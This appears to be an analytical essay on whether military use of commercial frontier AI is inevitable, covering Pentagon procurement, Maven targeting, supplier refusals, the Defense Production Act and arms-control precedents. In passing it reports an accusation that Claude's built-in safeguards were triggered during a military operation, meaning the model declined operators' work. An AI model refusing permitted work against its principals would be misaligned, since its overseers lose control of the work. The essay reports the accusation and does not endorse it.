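# Military use of commercial frontier AI: whether it is inevitable and how governments can make it safe and reliable

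## How commercial AI models reach armed forces

Commercial frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by private companies mainly for civilian customers. The best-known American examples are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Military use of these models is best documented in the United States. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was running Claude on a classified network by late 2024. By the end of August 2026, it was offering models from three other companies to its workforce of about three million.

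Military staff use commercial AI models for paperwork, intelligence analysis and target selection. Some people think no government or company could now stop this, while others think suppliers and legislatures can still refuse or restrict it. Either way, much depends on who trains a model, who runs it, who builds it into military software and who acts on its output.

### Frontier models and purpose-built systems

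Armed forces used AI long before today's chatbots existed. In the 1990s the US military planned the movement of troops and supplies with a program named the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, and in 2017 it started Project Maven, which used neural networks to recognise possible targets in battlefield imagery. Both are purpose-built military AI, meaning that developers design, train and test each system for one military task. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, contrasts such systems with foundation models, which learn broad patterns from their training data and which customers can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Most are large language models, programs that take in text (and increasingly images) and produce text in reply. Developers train them on data such as web pages, books and computer code.

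A military buyer can test a program that recognises tanks by showing it ten thousand labelled photographs and counting the mistakes. Nobody can draw up an equivalent set of tests for a program that accepts any question in plain English. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the output of such a program as "convincing but not always correct". The developer, rather than the buyer, also decides what the model learns, with millions of civilian customers in mind. The advantages for the buyer are that the model already exists and does useful work on tasks that nobody had planned for. The Harvard group adds that smaller states can license a model and avoid the cost of training their own.

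### How the Pentagon bought in

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a spending ceiling of $200 million. The stated purpose was "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), in which a model carries out a sequence of steps using software tools. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that the office did not name the missions, though the Pentagon had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. Some staff already had access to commercial models through systems the office listed: an Army workspace from the firm Ask Sage, the data platform Advana, and the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

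Five months later, on 9 December 2025, the Pentagon gave its workforce mass access to commercial models by launching a web portal, GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini for Government was the first product on it. The portal is cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The Department of War's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), said that a link to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". Searching can make invented answers rarer, but it cannot ensure that outputs are reliable. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the workforce to say he expected every member to log in and use AI daily.

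GenAI.mil had more than one million unique users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and almost 1.7 million by 2 July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. These counts show little about how often people come back or whether the answers help them. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly objected that the Pentagon had pointed only to the quantity of use as evidence of success (Warren, 2026).

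OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. It was added on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok for Government. One official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searches and ChatGPT for work on text, and that people should be able to choose (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until it broke with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to keep on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

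Separate agreements cover classified work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the eight companies may deploy their technology "for lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for classified networks.

### From developer to user

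Those eight companies do different jobs, because a model passes through several organizations before it reaches a soldier. The developer trains it. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on servers that the Pentagon has approved for a given level of secrecy. An integrator builds it into a military system, as Palantir, a data-analytics company, does for Maven. The military user then types a question or clicks on a recommendation. One company can fill two of these roles. Google develops Gemini and runs Gemini for Government on its own approved cloud, as Google Cloud (2025) announced. GenAI.mil needs hardly any integration, since staff chat with the model much as a civilian would.

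Developers cannot see how their models are used on classified networks. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical means of control and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company also stated in its court filings that its staff cannot read what military users type, and that an update reaches the model only if both the government and the cloud provider approve. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress how little it could do, since it was a litigant and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security. Its claim is still plausible, because a classified network has no open connection to a developer's own servers.

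The developer's work before delivery still affects how a model behaves afterwards. Training, for example, largely determines which requests the model will tend to decline. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that administration officials accused Anthropic of triggering Claude's internal safeguards during the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That accusation is compatible with Anthropic's account if the company had trained the safeguards in beforehand. The Pentagon can test a model before accepting it, so it has a chance to find such behaviour early.

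The integrator has more say over daily use than its position between developer and military suggests. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Maven's data. Palantir uses the platform to supply assistants that can search a unit's own records, as well as tools that let users build their own functions. Palantir's commercial customers pick a model from a catalogue. Users on classified networks had much less choice, and for a long time the model was Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had depended on one vendor and could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to a classified system takes a lot of work.

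By October 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar also said the switch had no operational impact, but Palantir has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the ability to switch models. Open-weight models shorten the supply chain because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models without the developer's consent or knowledge.

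Since March 2026, Pentagon staff have also been able to build their own agents for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, using a Google tool announced in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). People outside the supply chain know the least about it. In her letter, Warren asked what testing the Pentagon does to compare models for a given use and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. She wrote that all it had told Congress about the contracts was that they permit all lawful operational use on classified systems.

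### A scale of uses

The uses of these models fall along a scale, which runs roughly by how close the output comes to the use of force.

1. Office work. Staff draft, summarise and search documents. Pentagon officials have encouraged employees to write reports to Congress with GenAI.mil, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

2. Intelligence analysis. A model condenses reports or looks for patterns across them. Officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work, as Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports.

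3. Cyber operations. Models write and examine code, and so help people to defend networks or break into them. An Army captain, Ryan Hetrick, said that his team built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15; the figure, in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, is his own.

4. Planning. A model proposes courses of action, works through logistics or generates war games. The Harvard group gives a Chinese case, in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

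5. Target identification. Software picks out objects or people that a force might attack, and may rank them. An official at the agency that handled Maven's imagery credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official was anonymous, and CSIS takes the claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

6. Weapon guidance. Software steers a weapon or chooses what it hits. At the far end stands the autonomous weapon, which, once somebody activates it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

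The software is usually a decision-support system, from intelligence analysis to target identification. It informs or recommends, and a person releases the weapon. CSIS describes language models in Maven only in this supporting role. The closest example to weapon guidance comes from Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. Palantir staff told Rozouvan that parts of the company's platform can run automatically once a person has approved a target, with the software connecting the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

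The order is only approximate, because a cyber attack can do more damage than a bad plan that nobody carries out. A single product can also expand across the whole scale. Maven began with intelligence and now handles logistics, supply and budget data, as the Pentagon's AI chief explains in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Harmless material can also become sensitive when a model combines it. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave MeriTalk the example of a model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data. If asked which units will struggle over the next sixty days, the model may produce a list of the force's weak points that no single document contained.

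### One image through the Maven Smart System

Maven puts intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps on one screen. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. More than 20,000 people used Maven in May 2025. CSIS estimates that roughly 80,000 used it a year later, though that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Since October 2026, a new licence has let every Marine Corps command use Maven on any network its people can access.

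Suppose a satellite photographs a military depot. The picture enters Maven, where a purpose-built computer-vision model draws a yellow box around each object that resembles a vehicle. An analyst can confirm or reject each box. The confirmed detections, with their times and places, then go to a language model along with written reports about the depot. The analyst asks what has changed there this week, and the model generates a paragraph stating, for example, that a dozen launchers have arrived and that two reports mention fuel deliveries. The language model can write this summary from the detections and reports without processing the photograph itself.

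The analyst checks that paragraph and passes it to a commander. On the same screen, Maven lists the aircraft or missiles within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander decides, and a user can send the order and watch the result in the same system. The developer sees none of this. The cloud host keeps the servers running, and how Palantir has connected the model affects which records the model can search.

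A mistake can go unnoticed through all of these steps. If the vision software has marked a row of farm trucks as launchers and a hurried analyst has let it pass, the fluent paragraph that follows will report launchers and give no sign that the image was doubtful. Checking the paragraph against the software's markings won't reveal the error, because the two agree. Someone would have to go back to the image, which takes time.

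Maven is meant to save time. CSIS writes that it speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence CSIS offers is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Sankar, who rejects the idea that AI is picking the targets, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took fifty people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. By his figures, and assuming a forty-hour week, a planner's time per strike has fallen from about four hours to less than fifteen seconds, not counting any checking that other people do elsewhere in the process.

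## The argument that military use is inevitable

Time savings on that scale help to explain why many people regard military use of AI as inevitable. They do not all mean the same thing by it. The word can cover three claims:

- Some use: armed forces will use commercial frontier models for something.
- Every developer: armed forces will use the models of every leading developer, including developers that object.
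- Every purpose: armed forces will use the models for everything they do, including killing people.

Militaries already use commercial frontier AI for some purposes, but it is still an open question whether anything could reverse this. The Harvard group at the Belfer Center seems to have meant that some use is inevitable when it wrote of "the inevitable integration of AI into the military domain", because it went on to recommend testing standards and legal safeguards, which would have little point if use for every purpose were inevitable.

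In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports giving democracies the AI they need to defeat autocracies and adds, "I simply don't think there is any other way". This is an argument that military use is necessary rather than inevitable, since he would not need to urge governments to do what they would do anyway. He also rejects the claim that military use must extend to every purpose. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate and wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons.

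The Pentagon comes closest to claiming that the military will inevitably use AI for every purpose. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. This language lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. Hegseth was demanding this access rather than predicting how the military will use AI, and the law still rules out some purposes.

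### Dual use and the fear of falling behind

A model that can summarise insurance claims can also summarise intercepted messages. Elif Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, writes that even when companies deploy these models for civilian purposes, "their architecture renders them adaptable to defence contexts". Katja Bego's Chatham House paper on the AI race, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), describes a spectrum of "dual-use" technology. Commercial cloud services that also support armed forces are at the civilian end. AI targeting for drones is at the military end, but even that might help an oil company monitor remote installations.

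A developer that sells a capable general model therefore cannot be sure it has no military value. But a model that can be adapted to a military task may still be poorly suited to it. Many offices will tolerate an error in one summary out of fifty, but a targeting cell perhaps should not.

The next premise is that rival states will adopt AI whatever one's own state does. The Harvard group opened its paper with Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world" and Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead. Amodei gives the fullest version of this argument. He imagines that AI becomes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and that one country's armed forces control it while other countries have nothing comparable, and he compares the result to a war between humans and mice. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because the AI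 might find its submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. Drone defences and better cyberdefence would help only if the defender had AI of similar strength. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country that falls behind may be unable to catch up.

This argument concerns AI far more powerful than the models in Maven or GenAI.mil. It gives democracies a reason to stay at the frontier and learn how to use what they build, but it doesn't show that today's models should help pick targets. Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, which he thinks would be extremely effective. If he is right, how fast a rival adopts AI depends partly on what other countries sell to it.

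### A payoff table for two states

Game theory offers a simple model of the fear of falling behind. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt frontier AI for some military use. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. So A does better by adopting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both abstained. This prisoner's dilemma is the strongest argument that neither side has a real choice.

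The table assumes that the technology works. Suppose instead that it sometimes fails in ways that hurt its owner, through false intelligence, say, or strikes on the owner's own troops. Call the expected harm h and subtract it from the payoff of any state that adopts. With h = 1.5 the table becomes:

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A adopts | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

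Now A should abstain if B abstains (3 against 2.5) but should still adopt if B adopts (0.5 against 0). Both abstaining and both adopting are stable outcomes, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will adopt. Adopting is worth 0.5p + 2.5(1 − p) to A, and abstaining is worth 3(1 − p), so A does better by adopting when p is above 0.5. For any level of harm h, A should adopt when p is greater than h − 1.

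When h is below 1, A adopts regardless of what it expects B to do, as in the original dilemma. When h is between 1 and 2, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to adopt. When h is above 2, A does better to abstain even if it is certain that B will adopt, because a weapon that bad would leave A worse off than having none.

The harm varies widely by use. It is probably close to zero for drafting memos but may be very high for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He added that the weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, so he expects the harm to fall. A state following the rule would adopt AI for office work and hold back from autonomous weapons. It would face the same rival and have the same fears in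 both cases, so competition alone would not lead it to adopt every use.

There are two reasons to be less comfortable about this result. First, the table includes only harm to the owner. If an unreliable system mostly kills foreign civilians and the government that owns it doesn't much care, h stays low. If B's faulty system starts a war by accident, A suffers whether or not it has adopted AI, so that danger gives A no reason to abstain. Second, governments act on the harm they expect, which may be well below the true figure, so a government that overrates its software will adopt it and discover the harm later.

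### If one supplier refuses

Companies face a similar argument that if one supplier refuses the work, a competitor will take it. Rozenshtein notes that by late February 2026, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Amodei partly conceded the point when he promised in his statement to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider.

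A buyer can be likely to find a supplier even when each company is very likely to refuse. Suppose five companies decide independently and each has a 0.8 probability of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one supplies is about 0.67. With ten such companies, that chance rises to 0.89. To lower it to one half with five companies, each would need a refusal probability of about 0.87.

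Companies can lower the chance of supply by coordinating. If all five commit to a joint decision, and the probability that they refuse is 0.8, the chance of supply drops from 0.67 to 0.2. If three companies join the pact and two stay outside, there are in effect three independent decisions, and the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If one capable company is certain to supply, the chance is 1 whatever the others do.

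Assuming that companies decide independently can also overstate the chance that they all refuse. Each refusal leaves a larger contract for the remaining companies, which may make them less likely to refuse. Suppose the first company refuses with probability 0.8, but each of the other four refuses with probability only 0.6 because the contract is now larger. The chance that at least one company supplies the military is then about 0.90.

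These figures support the claim that some military use is inevitable, but they count against the claim that every developer will supply the military. Under the original assumptions, the chance that all five companies supply is 0.2^5, or about one in three thousand. A buyer that can easily replace a company that refuses also has little need for that company's model.

The calculation also assumes that models are interchangeable and can be replaced instantly. The Pentagon's research chief admitted that the department could not easily switch vendors, and the report that it had replaced Claude came more than seven months after Anthropic's refusal. A refusal may therefore delay a use by months, even if it does not prevent it.

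### What the state can compel

A government might also try to compel a company that refuses. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Three of its titles are still in force. Title I covers compulsion, Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes powers to gather information. President Biden used the Title VII powers to make AI companies report on their training runs.

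Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government make a company serve it ahead of other customers, and agencies do this routinely. The government can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. It has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. The first was to supply the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anybody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the law arguably favours the government here. The second was to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like a demand for a new product, and the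 regulations by default let a company reject orders for things it does not supply. It would also raise the question of whether a government may force a company to express values the company rejects.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defence before using Title I. The more easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier, as the argument about substitution assumes it can, the weaker its case for compelling one. If four other companies will supply an equivalent model, the fifth company's model is hardly scarce.

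The Act does not let the president seize a model, either. It once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, as Lawfare reported, and turned to the supply chain risk designation. It has since used the Act in less coercive ways. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a memo that invoked the Act's section on voluntary agreements between government and firms. In October Trump used the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

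Congress extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, in a stopgap funding law that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section-by-Section* summarises. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit the priority power to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might not limit it much, since the president declares national emergencies.

The assumption that a government can compel companies to cooperate is safer in China. The Harvard group notes that Chinese law requires domestic companies to cooperate with state security organs on request.

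### Open weights and the Chinese military's purchases

The government doesn't need to compel anybody to supply an open-weight model, because it can download the files and the developer cannot take them back. The developer can still keep its next model private. But it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do, on a copy on somebody else's machines.

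China offers the best evidence of this, and of rival adoption in general, because its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their purchasing notices. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They found that established defence companies still lead, but that nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers they analysed were firms that reported no state ownership ties. These firms won 764 contracts. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and many advertise products for both civilian and military customers.

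Some of this work is close to the use of force. South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* describes a Chengdu drone maker that sold the PLA a full combat system and a leading Beijing university that the PLA commissioned to improve targeting and coordination among drones. These look like purpose-built systems, so they don't show that the PLA picks targets with a chatbot.

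Evidence on frontier models is newer. CSET analysts have reviewed requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes that the PLA "is actively adopting commercially available LLMs". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools with DeepSeek built in, and that some pilots are under way. The report calls military deployment of DeepSeek "only ever a matter of time", given China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, a contractor can build such a tool without permission from DeepSeek or any American company.

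The PLA's requests for proposals and contract awards show what it wants and what it has agreed to buy. They leave little doubt that it is trying to adopt commercial models, but they do not show that the products work or that soldiers use them. The idea that nobody can withhold such models is only partly right, because developers trained many of them, including DeepSeek's, on chips designed in the United States. Washington can therefore make future models harder to train, even though it cannot recall published ones.

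### What governments and investors are spending

Investment figures also support this argument, though most of them cover much more than frontier models. Bego reports that private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October of that year, more than double the total for 2024.

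For fiscal 2027, the American administration has requested much larger sums, $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. The Harvard group cites an older forecast that military spending on AI worldwide would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. If Congress approved it, the $46 billion request alone would exceed that forecast, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of AI spending. Government-owned computers would also make open-weight models more useful to the Pentagon, which could run them without a commercial cloud host.

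Congress may well not approve the two requests. The administration put them into a separate $350 billion package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Republican leaders of the appropriations committee doubt that such a package can pass. Senate appropriators wrote an alternative bill with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that neither chamber had passed its defence spending bill by late October. Spending on this scale makes it very likely that military AI will grow, but it is much harder to tell how much of the money will go to Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT.

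### Which premises support which claims

| Premise | Some use | Every developer | Every purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability serves civil and military ends | Supports it | Shows that each model has military value, not that anyone will use it | Leaves reliability open |
| Rival states adopt AI | Supports it where harm to the owner is small | No support | Supports only the more reliable uses |
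| Competitors replace a supplier who refuses | Supports it unless suppliers coordinate | Counts against it | Supports each use that one capable supplier accepts |
| The state can compel a supplier | Supports it, though other routes are easier | Some support, largely untested in American courts | Some support for dropping contract limits, less for retraining |
| Nobody can withhold open-weight models | Strong support | Covers only developers that publish their weights | Removes the supplier's limits, but not those of law or reliability |

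The claim that armed forces will use some commercial frontier AI is about as secure as a political forecast can be, because several of the premises would each nearly establish it alone. The claim that they will use every developer's models depends mostly on compulsion. Davutoğlu describes a slower route, in which officials test models, seek early access and control the supply of chips until a company can no longer stay neutral. That may be happening, but a company can be deeply involved in national security policy while the armed forces use another company's model.

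The claim that militaries will inevitably use AI for every purpose is the weakest. It holds only if models are reliable enough for each purpose, or the government accepts their failures, and if legislatures don't prohibit any of these uses. Open weights and the ability to switch suppliers undermine one safeguard, a supplier's refusal to permit a use, but they don't affect what a government forbids its own forces to do.

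Belief that military use is inevitable probably helps to bring it about, but only under certain conditions. In the payoff table, the belief makes no difference when harm is very low or very high. At levels of harm in between, a government that is sure its rival will adopt AI adopts it too, which confirms the rival's fears. The belief can affect suppliers in the same way. If a general belief that refusal is futile lowers each company's probability of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that at least one of five companies supplies the military rises from 0.67 to 0.97. Threats work similarly. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change behaviour.

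Some evidence points to such a spiral between states. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, CSET researchers describe a "cycle of iterative technological change" in which Washington and Beijing push each other to escalate. But that shows each side reacting to the other's programmes, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a belief in inevitability from the effect of a real threat. People who hold that belief don't always favour fewer limits, either. The Harvard group and Amodei both take military use as given and argue for restricting it.

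Governments can also get p wrong. An American planner who reads Chinese tenders learns what the PLA wants, and a Chinese planner who reads the Pentagon's budget request sees $46 billion that Congress has not approved. If each treats the other's wishes as capabilities, both may adopt systems they would have rejected had they known how few working systems the other side had.

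## The argument that military use can be refused or narrowed

Most people who argue for restraint accept that armed forces will use commercial AI for something. In *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, Afina (2023), a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote that it was too late to prevent military use of AI and that armed forces would only become more dependent on it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had argued from much the same premise that democracies were obliged to build military software because their rivals would not stop. Afina concluded instead that governments had to regulate the companies and strengthen democratic oversight of what they sell.

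### Choosing the purpose, the pace and the safeguards

Even if some military use is certain, officials still decide which uses to buy, how fast to field them and what protections to demand. War on the Rocks criticises a Pentagon mandate to deploy models within 30 days, arguing that operators will learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Whether or not that prediction is right, the Pentagon, not China, chose the 30-day deadline.

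AI companies can also choose which safeguards to seek. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, said the company's classified contract allows access only through the cloud, which keeps its models out of weapons and sensors that must run software on board. OpenAI also wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the Pentagon used the models, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

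Others would limit military use by purpose. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. For other AI systems, it asks only that suppliers make sure the systems do not contribute to violations of international law.

History offers some support for the idea that an arms race need not dictate safety standards. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that American engineers devised their first formal methods for judging nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000, roughly the risk people accept in everyday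 life. This precedent may not apply to military targeting, though, because a targeting cell may well have to work faster than the enemy's, and power stations face no such pressure.

The best reply rests on that difference. A safeguard that causes delays is easier to accept in peacetime than in a war, and the officials who adopted it can drop it when war comes. Suppliers may not be able to stop them. An analysis from Fudan University argues that the Pentagon weakens each company's power to enforce its own usage policy by buying from several at once, and that the real limits shift to procurement terms and network rules. Governments can narrow military use, but whether the limits last depends on how hard they are to remove.

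### Weapons that states have given up

Governments have bound themselves more firmly by treaty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts landmines, cluster munitions, exploding bullets, biological weapons and blinding lasers among the successes of arms control, but stresses that these successes have limits. States agreed to give up biological weapons and blinding lasers for similar reasons, but the two agreements fared very differently.

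The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had unilaterally ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer states to copy, so the great powers had an interest in banning them for everyone.

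The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a vast biological weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it, and still has none. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that verification talks failed over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Those disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Even so, the United States did not restart its offensive programme, and no government openly claims a right to have one.

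The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is much narrower. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies use other lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. Several countries had been developing blinding weapons, but few had fielded any, so governments had little to give up. The Red Cross campaigned for a ban, arguing that the injury lasts for life, and generals could imagine their own troops as the victims. Since then, no army has been reliably documented blinding enemy soldiers with lasers on any scale. The ban may deserve only part of the credit, since armies had many other ways to disable a soldier.

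Whether states can agree to limit military AI may depend on two properties that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared across 24 military technologies. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widespread technology exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. States almost never reached agreements on technologies that were both widespread and hard to distinguish, such as cyber weapons and drones. Modern biotechnology is in the same group, and its treaty lacks verification. Lasers are also widespread, but laser weapons are distinct enough for states to have agreed limits without inspections.

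| Condition | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect violations | Poorly | Fairly well, once armies use them | Large training runs perhaps, military use hardly at all |
| Military and civilian versions are separable | Poorly | Fairly well | Hardly at all |
| Other means can do the job | Yes | Yes | For many tasks, at a cost in people and time |

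Military use of a frontier model is hard to detect, even if training one seems easier to detect than making biological weapons because it takes thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a cooled building. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Confirming that a company trained a model also would not show whether an army later used it to rank targets.

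When a ban would be hard to verify, states sometimes ban only what they can observe. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors. The equivalent for AI would be to ban a particular act, such as letting a weapon choose a human target without anyone's approval. Yet even that is difficult to observe, because a drone strike leaves the same damage whether the drone or its operator chose the target.

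AI comes closer to meeting the last condition, having a substitute, because people did most of this work before. An army that removed AI from its targeting cell could go back to staff officers, though CSIS's comparison of 20 people with AI to more than 2,000 without it suggests that it might need many more of them. People could not take over from AI on a drone that has lost its radio link.

Supporters of arms control concede much of this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that agreements without credible verification may bring little security, and treats the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. *The dilemma of dual-use AI*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, calls AI hard to contain. Sceptics' best reply is that states gave up biological weapons and blinding lasers because they had little need of them, while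 they want AI for almost everything. That seems right about AI as a whole and makes a general ban unlikely to succeed, but it is a weaker argument against banning one use that armies could manage without.

### The wrong tool for the job

Some critics want restraint even without a treaty, because they think general-purpose models do military work badly. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, has made this case most fully. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) start with training data, which includes personal information that developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Attackers can recover some of this information from a model's answers, so keeping the model's parameters secret doesn't fully protect the data. An enemy might use a commercial model to identify, watch or target people whose data the developer collected.

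This part of the case is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. If a developer scraped a fact from a public website, an enemy could have scraped it too. The danger is greater with data from brokers, and probably greatest when a contractor has trained a model further on military records.

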